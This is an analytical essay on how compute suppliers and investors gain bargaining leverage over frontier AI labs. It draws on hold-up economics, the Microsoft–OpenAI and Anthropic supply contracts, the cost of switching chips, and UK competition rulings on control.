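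The number of suppliers may therefore matter less than what those suppliers do besides rent out machines. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which outside companies provide buildings, power and operations while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The plan is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on suppliers that also compete with it. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic but does not sell Claude through a cloud catalogue, and Anthropic owes it rent whether or not a new model appears. But Broadcom also finances some of that rent and bought Anthropic shares in November, so it too has an interest in the lab's growth.

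Further money from the cloud companies also comes with conditions. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, and that Google can defer part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A delayed release could cause Anthropic to miss those targets. But Google promised at most $20 billion, and it used up half of that when it bought about $10 billion of shares at the time of the listing. Anthropic already has more than ten times the remaining amount in cash and investments, so it could refuse to rush a model for the sake of that money.

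## How prior investment gives a partner bargaining power

Cash helps a lab refuse a partner's demand, but the lab's bargaining position also depends on what it has already built around the partner's systems. Its engineers write software for the partner's chips, and its sales staff sign up customers through the partner's catalogue. Much of this work would lose its value if the lab left. The partner can then extract better terms, which economists call hold-up.

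### How hold-up works

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed price of $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 to run, so the printer breaks even. Only one other publisher could use the press where it stands, and that publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to $3,500. The printer would not have bought the press if offered that daily payment, but now does better by accepting it than by refusing.

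The $2,000 a day that the publisher can take is a quasi-rent:

quasi-rent = value inside the relationship − outside option

The outside option is what a party would have if the relationship ended. Klein and colleagues use "quasi-rent" more broadly, to mean everything the press earns above its running costs and its value if moved elsewhere. They call the $2,000 the "appropriable" part.

The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that cannot find another press by tomorrow will lose sales, so the printer can ask for more money, perhaps by claiming that the machine has broken down. Such claims are hard to disprove in court. A cloud company could similarly blame a chip shortage for a delay, and the lab would struggle to show that the delay was deliberate. Neither side needs a monopoly at the start, since the publisher may have had dozens of printers to choose from before it came to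 rely on one.

A perfect contract would prevent all this, but Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, explains that nobody can write one because people cannot foresee everything and some will take advantage of what the contract leaves out. When something unexpected happens, both sides would gain by adapting, but each wants as much of the gain as it can get. Williamson associates this behaviour with deceit. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, thinks this is misleading because one party can hold up another openly. A holdup requires only an event that the contract does not cover and a party with too little reputation at stake to restrain it.

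Someone still has to decide what happens in situations the contract does not cover. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that the right to decide belongs to whoever owns the asset. If a publisher wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. The publisher and the owner will normally agree, since both can profit, but the owner can charge more because it could refuse.

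Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer. If the customer owns the yacht, the customer and the chef split the 240 equally, and the chef gets 120. If the skipper owns it, the skipper can keep the chef off the boat and so claims a third of the 240, leaving the chef with 80. Because the chef expects to get back less than the 100 the training requires, the chef doesn't learn the cuisine.

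Hart and Moore distinguish the right to control an asset from the right to its profits. In their theory, a cloud company's power over a lab comes mainly from owning the data centres, because it can shut the lab out of them, and much less from owning non-voting shares in the lab.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that Halyard, the imaginary lab, gains 10 a year from working with its cloud company and could gain 9 with another. The partner can make it concede at most 1, because Halyard would leave if pushed further. Halyard then rewrites its training software for the partner's chips and starts selling through the partner's catalogue. For simplicity, its gain stays at 10, but it would now gain only 4 by moving. The partner can now make it concede up to 6.

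How much Halyard concedes also depends on what the partner would lose by carrying out a threat to leave. Suppose the partner gains 5 a year from Halyard and could gain 4.5 by renting the same chips to someone else. If they split, Halyard would lose 6 and the partner only 0.5. But if the partner has built a data centre to Halyard's design and could earn only 1 by renting it to anyone else, the partner would lose 4 from a split, and Halyard could make demands of its own.

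Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, sets out the usual assumption that the two sides share equally whatever they gain by staying together. Halyard's concession is then half the difference between the two losses:

concession = (Halyard's loss − partner's loss) ÷ 2

| Situation | Halyard's loss from a break | Partner's loss from a break | Halyard's concession |
|---|---|---|---|
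| Before integration | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After integration | 6 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| After integration, with a data centre built for Halyard | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The difference in the formula measures, in money, what resource dependence theory calls power imbalance. Moore warns that the theory's predictions can change radically under a different model of bargaining. In some models, a threat to leave affects the outcome only if the party making it would be better off leaving. Halyard's partner would get 4.5 by leaving and 5 by staying, so Halyard could ignore the threat.

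A threat is therefore most believable when the partner would lose little by carrying it out. Klein and colleagues considered a printer's threat to remove the press credible because removing it could quickly do the publisher great harm. That harm explains why the publisher would fear the threat, but the printer might also lose later business from customers who heard about it.

A shareholding further raises what a break would cost the partner. If the partner owned a quarter of Halyard, it would also bear a quarter of Halyard's loss of 6, so a break would cost it 2 rather than 0.5. The threat that would cost the partner least is probably a delay. A partner that delivers new chips three months late keeps its customer and its shares, and can deny that the delay was a threat.

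### When the supplier is exposed

Suppliers also make investments that depend on one customer. In the case economists cite most often, Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had gone elsewhere, Fisher could not quickly have switched those plants to making bodies for other carmakers. General Motors therefore agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%.

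This contract protected Fisher but left General Motors exposed. Demand for closed cars rose sharply, and in 1922 General Motors asked Fisher to build body plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, a request the contract did not cover. According to Klein, Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay half of the extra capital. The pricing formula still included an allowance for Fisher to fund its own plants, so Fisher's profits rose at General Motors' expense. General Motors already owned 60% of Fisher, but those shares were held in a voting trust over which Fisher had a veto. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

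Economists still argue about the facts of this case. Ronald Coase, who founded this field of economics, thought that the prospect of future business usually deters such behaviour. Klein accepts that contracts and reputations usually work, but thinks they can fail after a large enough surprise.

Exclusivity may have served a similar purpose for Microsoft, which was building a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. Anthropic's guaranteed minimum payments protect its cloud suppliers in a similar way. A data centre is probably easier to reuse than a car-body plant, at least while chips are scarce. In a glut, a cloud company would have more trouble replacing a large lab as a customer, so the lab could bargain harder unless its own sales had also fallen.

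### The negotiation over Microsoft's consent

The best-documented bargaining of this kind took place in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, still under the nonprofit's formal control. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) explains that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval. The plan would replace Microsoft's right to a capped share of OpenAI's profits with a fixed stake in the company. OpenAI had also promised the change to recent investors. Delay was expensive for OpenAI because SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could halve a $40 billion investment if the change was not complete by the end of 2025.

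Microsoft could wait more easily than OpenAI. Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft was ready to walk away and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. Techzine's *Microsoft ready to abandon negotiations with OpenAI over billion dollar alliance* adds that Microsoft would do this unless it was offered terms at least as good. The threat was easy to believe because Microsoft already had the contract. But walking away could have hurt Microsoft too, because OpenAI's funding was at risk, and with it the value of Microsoft's investment.

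OpenAI's threats were riskier. The Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of breaking competition law, which Axios said could backfire by bringing tighter oversight of OpenAI itself. Microsoft also wanted to change a term in the existing contract that would sharply reduce its access once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

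The two companies also disagreed about Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI reportedly planned to buy. The 2023 contract gave Microsoft access to technology that OpenAI acquired, but OpenAI wanted an exception for Windsurf because Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sold a competing product.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Microsoft both improved their alternatives to their partnership. OpenAI arranged computing capacity with Oracle, SoftBank and Google. Microsoft hired more AI leaders and added Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its cloud catalogue.

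Profit's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement* says the companies discussed giving Microsoft a stake of between 20% and 49%. In June 2025, Axios relayed a report that OpenAI was offering about 33% if Microsoft gave up its claim to future profits. That October, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft had received 27%. The companies said the stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which diluted earlier investors, so the lower figure does not show that Microsoft lost the argument.

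According to the companies' announcement, Microsoft extended its rights to OpenAI's technology to 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI obtained Microsoft's consent to its restructuring and no longer had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply its computing power before going to a rival. The companies revised their contract again in April 2026.

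This outcome fits hold-up theory, since Microsoft secured longer rights and a very large order while OpenAI was under pressure to close the deal. But it also fits an ordinary exchange, since Microsoft had paid for its earlier rights and gave some of them up. Neither company has published what it expected to have without a deal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain each side took. The press accounts of the talks describe disputes over money, technology and computing, but mention no demand by Microsoft about a safety test or a release date.

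### What a lab can do about hold-up

One remedy is to keep a second supplier available. Suppose Halyard spends 0.5 a year keeping its software usable on another company's chips, which raises its outside option from 4 to 7 if that company has chips to spare. Its gain with the main partner falls to 9.5, but it would now lose only 2.5 from a break. If the partner would still lose 0.5, Halyard's concession falls from 2.75 to 1, and it keeps 8.5 a year instead of 7.25. Klein and colleagues would count the 0.5 Halyard spends as a cost of hold-up, since Halyard would not spend it if it could trust its partner's promises.

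Long contracts can fix prices and stop a supplier from cutting off a lab, but they cannot cover everything. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, describes a "self-enforcing range" within which contract terms and reputation together keep both sides to their agreement. A large enough change in the market pushes them outside that range. The market for compute has changed very fast, so a ten-year contract seems unlikely to stay within the range for its full term. Reputation also restrains a partner less near the end of a relationship, when it has less future business to lose, so a lab may have reason to worry if its partner is developing models to replace the lab's.

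The third remedy is ownership. A lab that owned its data centres could not be shut out of them, though it would still need chips, electricity and a great deal of capital. The partner could instead buy the lab. That would end the bargaining between them, but the partner could then dismiss individual managers and researchers, whereas a supplier can only stop dealing with the lab as a whole. The partner might promise not to interfere in safety decisions, but Grossman and Hart doubted that an owner could make such a promise binding, because ownership carries the right to decide whatever nobody specified in advance. For mission guardians, a buyout could therefore be worse than dependence on the partner.

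### Leverage over price and leverage over safety

Hold-up theory explains how a partner can get more money, but it does not show that a partner can make a lab less careful. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always renegotiate to the decision that gives them the most in total. Ownership affects how they divide the gain and how much each invests beforehand.

Suppose Halyard's safety committee wants a twelve-week delay for testing. Halyard would give up as much as 2 for the delay, which would cost the partner 1 in lost fees. The partner can make Halyard give up at most 6. If the partner demands an end to the delay, it gains 1 in fees but Halyard loses 2, so the partner can take only 4 more in money, for a total of 5. If it allows the delay and asks only for money, it can take 6, so a partner that cares only about money does better by leaving the safety decision alone.

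This result might not hold in practice. Halyard might not have the cash, and might offer an earlier release instead. The executives who negotiate might value the delay less than the committee does. Bargaining can also break down. General Motors and Fisher were deadlocked over a new Buick body plant in 1925 and 1926, while Fisher kept supplying the bodies from a less efficient site. Moore thinks such failures matter more in the real world than in the original theory.

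Harm to the public is a separate problem. If Halyard would give up only 0.5 for the delay, the two companies gain by dropping it, even if the tests would save outsiders from a far larger loss. They would gain even if Halyard could change suppliers overnight, so dependence would not be the cause of that harm.

The 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reduced one of the OpenAI board's governance powers. Under the earlier contract, the board could end much of Microsoft's access by deciding that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under the new one, an independent panel of experts has to verify that claim. The board gave up some of its discretion in a deal that it needed Microsoft to sign, but that discretion concerned Microsoft's licence. The board did not need to declare AGI to delay an unsafe model.

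## Exclusive contracts, chips and the cost of changing partner

A lab that wants to leave its partner can face three barriers. A contract may forbid the move, the lab's software may not run on another company's chips, or nobody else may have enough chips free. OpenAI spent years negotiating its way out of an exclusive contract. Anthropic has rented chips from both Google and Amazon since 2023, and has worked mainly on software compatibility and chip supply.

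### OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

OpenAI announced its exclusive contract with Microsoft in July 2019, together with Microsoft's first investment (OpenAI, 2019). According to Microsoft (2019), OpenAI would also move its existing services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. By January 2023 the arrangement covered all of OpenAI's research, products and application programming interfaces (APIs), which Microsoft (2023) said were powered by Azure. OpenAI therefore could not train models or serve customers on a rival's cloud unless Microsoft agreed.

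In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI had to let Microsoft offer to supply any new capacity before turning to a rival. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. OpenAI could now train models outside Azure, but its API had to stay there under a contract that ran to 2030. The right of first refusal probably also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position, because a rival has less reason to prepare a good offer if Microsoft can match it.

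Microsoft lost that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could now also offer its non-API products on any cloud, and sell API access to US national-security customers wherever they kept their data. For everyone else, the API remained exclusive to Azure. The next month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models*.

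A much larger agreement with Amazon followed on 27 February 2026. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $35 billion depended on conditions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, the AI chips that Amazon designs. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run teams of AI agents. The two companies would also develop a "stateful runtime environment" for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service.

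The word "stateful" mattered because of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. With a stateless API, the customer sends everything the model needs in each request, and the service keeps nothing for the next one. A stateful service keeps a record of earlier work, connected tools and the user's permissions. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs, including any stateless requests that arose from the work with Amazon. But an agent with a memory still has to query the model at every step, and the two companies could disagree about whether those queries counted as stateless API requests.

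Microsoft considered suing OpenAI and Amazon, according to a Financial Times report. Tanna (2026) relayed the report in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* but could not verify it. Microsoft's executives reportedly thought that offering Frontier through AWS would violate the spirit of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, if not its letter. The companies were trying to settle the matter before Frontier's launch on AWS.

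Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's products would still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft did not support the capabilities they needed. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* interpreted the amendment as freeing OpenAI to honour its agreement with Amazon. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said OpenAI's models would reach AWS within weeks.

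OpenAI signed a deal that Microsoft might have challenged in court, and two months later Microsoft gave up the exclusive rights on which a lawsuit would have been based. Having a second rich partner probably helped OpenAI get this result. In return, Microsoft no longer had to share its own revenue with OpenAI.

OpenAI also took on new obligations as it escaped the old ones. If its cloud partnership with Amazon ends, Amazon no longer has to invest whatever remains of the $35 billion, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. OpenAI can now leave either company, but doing so would be expensive. None of the announced terms sets a date for releasing a model. The rule that products appear first on Azure covers only the order in which clouds get a model, so OpenAI's safety committee could delay a release everywhere without breaking it.

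### Moving a model to different chips

Even without an exclusive contract, a lab's software may run well only on its partner's chips. The model itself is easy to copy, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The programs that train and run the model are much harder to move to different chips. Frontier labs mainly use three kinds of chip: Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

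A model's main work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Engineers write short programs called kernels that tell a chip how to divide each grid, which pieces to keep in its small, fast memory and in what order to multiply them. The best choices depend on the chip's design, and a kernel written for an Nvidia GPU will not run on Trainium. Engineers have to rewrite the most important kernels, or performance will suffer. For the rest of the code, they rely on a compiler, such as XLA for Google's TPUs, to translate general instructions into ones for a particular chip. A compiler may rearrange calculations to save time, which can introduce errors that did not occur on the old chip.

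Trainium and TPU chips also link directly to their neighbours in a grid, whereas Nvidia's chips communicate through switches, as the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis explains. In a 4 × 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrap around, a message between the two most distant chips has to cross six links. Engineers who move a model from Nvidia's chips to such a grid may need to divide it differently, so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together.

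Finally, engineers must check that the model's answers are as good on the new chips as on the old ones. Different chips may round numbers at different points in a calculation. Suppose a model gives one candidate for the next word a probability of 0.4010 and another 0.4005. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI, both round to about 0.4004, so the two words tie. In a 32-bit format, the first word is still ahead. If two parts of the program use different formats, they can rank different words first.

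A mismatch of this kind affected Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic ran Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and aimed for the same quality on all of them. In December 2024, its engineers had found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token (a word or part of a word) from consideration. They added a temporary fix and later traced the problem to calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision that ranked different tokens highest.

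In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the temporary fix, which they thought they no longer needed. But the fix had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs. Whether the error appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient, and worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

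A separate configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and was unrelated to the type of chip. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September but didn't finish installing the fix on Amazon's Bedrock until 18 September.

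Anthropic had long experience with all three kinds of chip and was not changing supplier when these faults occurred, so a lab moving to unfamiliar chips in a hurry would probably have more trouble. Anthropic's usual checks, which include safety evaluations, missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A lab might need to repeat its safety evaluations on new hardware before it could trust the earlier results. Anthropic did not report that any of the faults had weakened Claude's safeguards.

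A lab can sometimes change suppliers and keep the same kind of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists Nvidia capacity from Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, and TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic could move work from Microsoft to Lambda with fairly small changes to its software. To leave Amazon, it would have to move its Trainium work to another kind of chip, because it gets Trainium only from Amazon.

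### Finding enough capacity elsewhere

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it expects to use it, according to Tom's Hardware. Its first AMD chips are due in 2027, and some of the TPUs it has arranged for are due between 2028 and 2031. A lab that fell out with its cloud company today might be legally free to leave and have software ready to run elsewhere, but still have to wait more than a year for enough chips.

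Chip shortages and slow power connections can add to the delay. Anthropic has warned that natural disasters or tensions with China could interrupt supplies from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. It also warned investors that permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages could delay power connections for data centres, according to UA.News. In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules for data centres and other large users, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

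A signed order can also fall through. Lambda has agreed to supply Anthropic with about $41.3 billion of Nvidia capacity, but either company can cancel $34.9 billion of that if Lambda does not secure a lease on the facility in time.

Sometimes a lab finds a supplier that has already built what it needs. Anthropic signed its contracts with SpaceXAI between May and October 2026 and expected the full capacity by December. SpaceXAI could deliver quickly because it already had a large data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs in the part covered by the first deal. Few companies have that many chips to spare.

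The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceXAI's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. Anthropic was then due to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month, so the estimate equals roughly two and a half to four months' rent. The contracts have since grown to about $3.1 billion a month, so a move would presumably cost more now. The estimate applies only if Anthropic could find other chips.

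The three barriers overlap in time, because a lab can serve out its notice period and rewrite its software while it waits for chips. Only the final checks have to wait until the new chips arrive. A simple formula for the time a lab needs to leave is therefore:

time to leave = longest of (notice period, software work, wait for chips) + final checks

Suppose Halyard, the imaginary lab, must give 3 months' notice, needs 6 months to adapt its software and has to wait 15 months for chips. These periods can overlap, but a month of checks must follow, so Halyard can leave after 16 months. Removing the notice period or adapting the software in advance wouldn't shorten this, because Halyard would still be waiting for chips. If another company had spare chips available in 2 months, Halyard could leave after 7 months, or after 4 if its software was ready. Portable software therefore helps a lab leave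 quickly only when another company has spare chips.

### Anthropic's attempts to become more independent

Anthropic has built what it calls an orchestration layer, software that assigns its computing work to chips across its suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the software covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and that Anthropic says it took "years of significant investment to build". If one supplier fails, Anthropic can give the remaining chips to its most urgent work, for example by keeping Claude running for customers and postponing an experiment. But the software cannot create capacity, so in a crisis Anthropic would still have to choose which work to stop.

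The company's other attempt is the Anthropic Direct plan to lease its own computing equipment. Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases around the end of September 2026, and Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. By June, Anthropic had already signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centres with over one gigawatt of combined capacity, according to a report by The Information that the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd relayed. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a joint platform with Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC that will build data centres for Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and GIC will own the platform.

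This changes who could cut off Anthropic's access to the machines it uses. Macquarie and GIC do not sell a rival to Claude, and like Broadcom they would presumably be owed rent whether or not a new model appeared. A cloud company that competes with Anthropic might prefer to keep scarce chips for its own models, but the new landlords cannot easily withhold a building they have leased to Anthropic.

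Anthropic still needs other companies' chips and credit. Forkast describes an arrangement in which a separate financing company buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom's credit backs the debt instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic's executives had also discussed having Google guarantee some of its data-centre rent. Google declined to comment on the report. With such a guarantee, Anthropic would have a landlord outside big tech but would still depend on a big-tech company to keep the data centre.

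Anthropic Direct also does little to reduce Anthropic's reliance on the cloud companies for sales, about half of which still go through them. Anthropic could move all its computing into leased buildings and still lose customers if Amazon promoted another company's model above Claude. Much of the new capacity does not exist yet, so the plan cannot help much with a dispute in the next few months.

### How quickly the labs could leave

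No lab has published an exit plan, so the times below are rough estimates based on contract terms and the usual wait for new capacity. They show how long a lab would need to move most of its work, though it could move a small part much sooner.

| Departure | In 2023 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI from Microsoft | Blocked unless Microsoft agreed | One to two years, with large purchases still promised |
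| OpenAI from Amazon | No partnership | A year or more, with the loss of any investment not yet made |
| Anthropic from Amazon | Probably some months | One to two years, with minimum payments until 2036 |
| Anthropic from Google | Probably some months | One to two years, with minimum payments until 2033 |
| Anthropic from SpaceXAI | No partnership | 90 days' notice from early 2027, but replacing the chips could take longer |
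| DeepMind from Google | Impossible unless Google sold it | Unchanged |

OpenAI's position has improved the most. In 2023 it could not have left Microsoft even if another company had offered it all the chips it needed. It now works with several suppliers and can sell through any of them. But the $250 billion it promised Microsoft would be hard to escape, and Microsoft will keep its licence until 2032 even if OpenAI takes its computing elsewhere.

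Anthropic may find it harder to leave a large supplier now than it would have in 2023, even though it has more suppliers. In 2023 it was small enough that another cloud company could probably have taken on its work within months, although chips were scarce then too. In late 2026 very few companies could replace what Amazon or Google provides. If Anthropic left Amazon, it would also have to pay both Amazon and the replacement for a time, because its guaranteed payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year. But losing one supplier would now stop a smaller part of its work.

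Threatening to leave would do little to help either lab in a dispute over safety, because a safety committee and a cloud company might disagree about a release for a few weeks, while the lab would need a year or more to move. A long contract protects the capacity a lab has already ordered, but the partner has more freedom over future orders. Labs keep needing more chips and order them a year or more ahead, so they will often be negotiating for the next model's chips while a safety committee is deciding whether to release the current model.

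## What competition authorities found about control

Outsiders rarely learn whether a cloud company has used its chips to influence a lab, because the contracts and emails that would show it are confidential, but competition authorities can demand those documents. In 2024 and 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled on five deals between big-tech companies and AI developers, and staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on three partnerships. Both agencies were assessing competition, not safety, but they examined how much influence the big-tech companies had over the developers.

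### The ladder of control in UK merger law

UK merger law applies when two businesses come under common ownership or control. The CMA can act well before one company buys another outright, because the law recognises three levels of control. They appear in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the full text of its ruling on OpenAI:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing a proposal.
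- De facto control is the ability to determine the company's policy without holding a majority of its votes.
- A controlling interest is outright legal control, normally through more than half the votes.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and reach commercial goals.

Voting rights are the simplest evidence of control. A British company needs 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, for example to rewrite its constitution. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block one, and a smaller holding may be enough if others don't vote. If the holders of 80% of the votes take part, a shareholder with 21% casts about 26% of the votes (21 ÷ 80).

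Board seats, loans and supply contracts also count. The guidance cited in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower adopts a particular policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the acquirer. This resembles the form of hollowing out in which guardians never use a power because they fear displeasing a partner, although the CMA looks for it in commercial strategy.

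The CMA applied these ideas to AI in May 2024, when it ruled on Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral. It said that a contract to supply compute or distribute models can create material influence if the developer becomes so dependent that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. The supplier need not own any shares, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised this test as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any big-tech investment in an AI developer. But a test limited to votes and board seats would have missed most of the dependence that critics of these partnerships worry about.

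When the CMA finds that one company has influence over another, it can review the deal only if the target has enough UK turnover (more than £70 million in the 2024 cases) or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA must act within four months of the deal taking place or the important facts coming to light, though a later move to a higher level of control counts as a new merger. If a deal meets all these conditions, the CMA assesses whether it would substantially lessen competition.

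### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, so nearly all the work took place in the preliminary stage.

By then the deadline for reviewing Microsoft's first investment had long passed. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold no products in the UK. It believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since that year, and Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation. The CMA could therefore review only a rise from material influence to de facto control, and it looked for one in Microsoft's roles as OpenAI's investor, compute supplier and licensee.

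As an investor, Microsoft had few formal rights. Its 2019 and 2021 contracts gave it the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 contracts removed that right. Internal documents showed that Microsoft had more influence in practice, and the CMA found instances in which it used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI became less reliant on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.

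The findings on compute support the critics more strongly. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's control of compute gave it a way to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which could affect OpenAI's incentives to act independently. This had already affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used rival clouds. The CMA deleted the details from the published text at the companies' request. Even after Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights in January 2025, the CMA thought Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

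Microsoft's licence and other contract terms also gave it some influence over OpenAI's deals with other companies. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. In the same period, Apple proposed building ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to accept. OpenAI also competed directly with Microsoft. Microsoft told the CMA that ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI announced in August 2023, targeted Microsoft's business customers.

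The CMA considered Microsoft an influential actor in the events of November 2023, but not a driver of them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and told Microsoft less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft then temporarily hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. The CMA thought he might not have returned without this support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also pressured the board. Altman consulted Microsoft about the proposed new directors, but Microsoft's role in choosing them was not decisive.

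The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not determine its commercial policy. OpenAI had found new investors, arranged compute elsewhere and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute, so an earlier ruling might have come out differently. Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, warned that it concerned only jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

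The ruling also reports that in late 2024, while OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its investor rights to gain more influence over the lab. The CMA responded that the way Microsoft may have used this right was consistent with a high degree of influence. This makes hold-up a more plausible explanation of the negotiation, but OpenAI was describing the other side in those talks, and the published text does not identify the extra influence Microsoft wanted.

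### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

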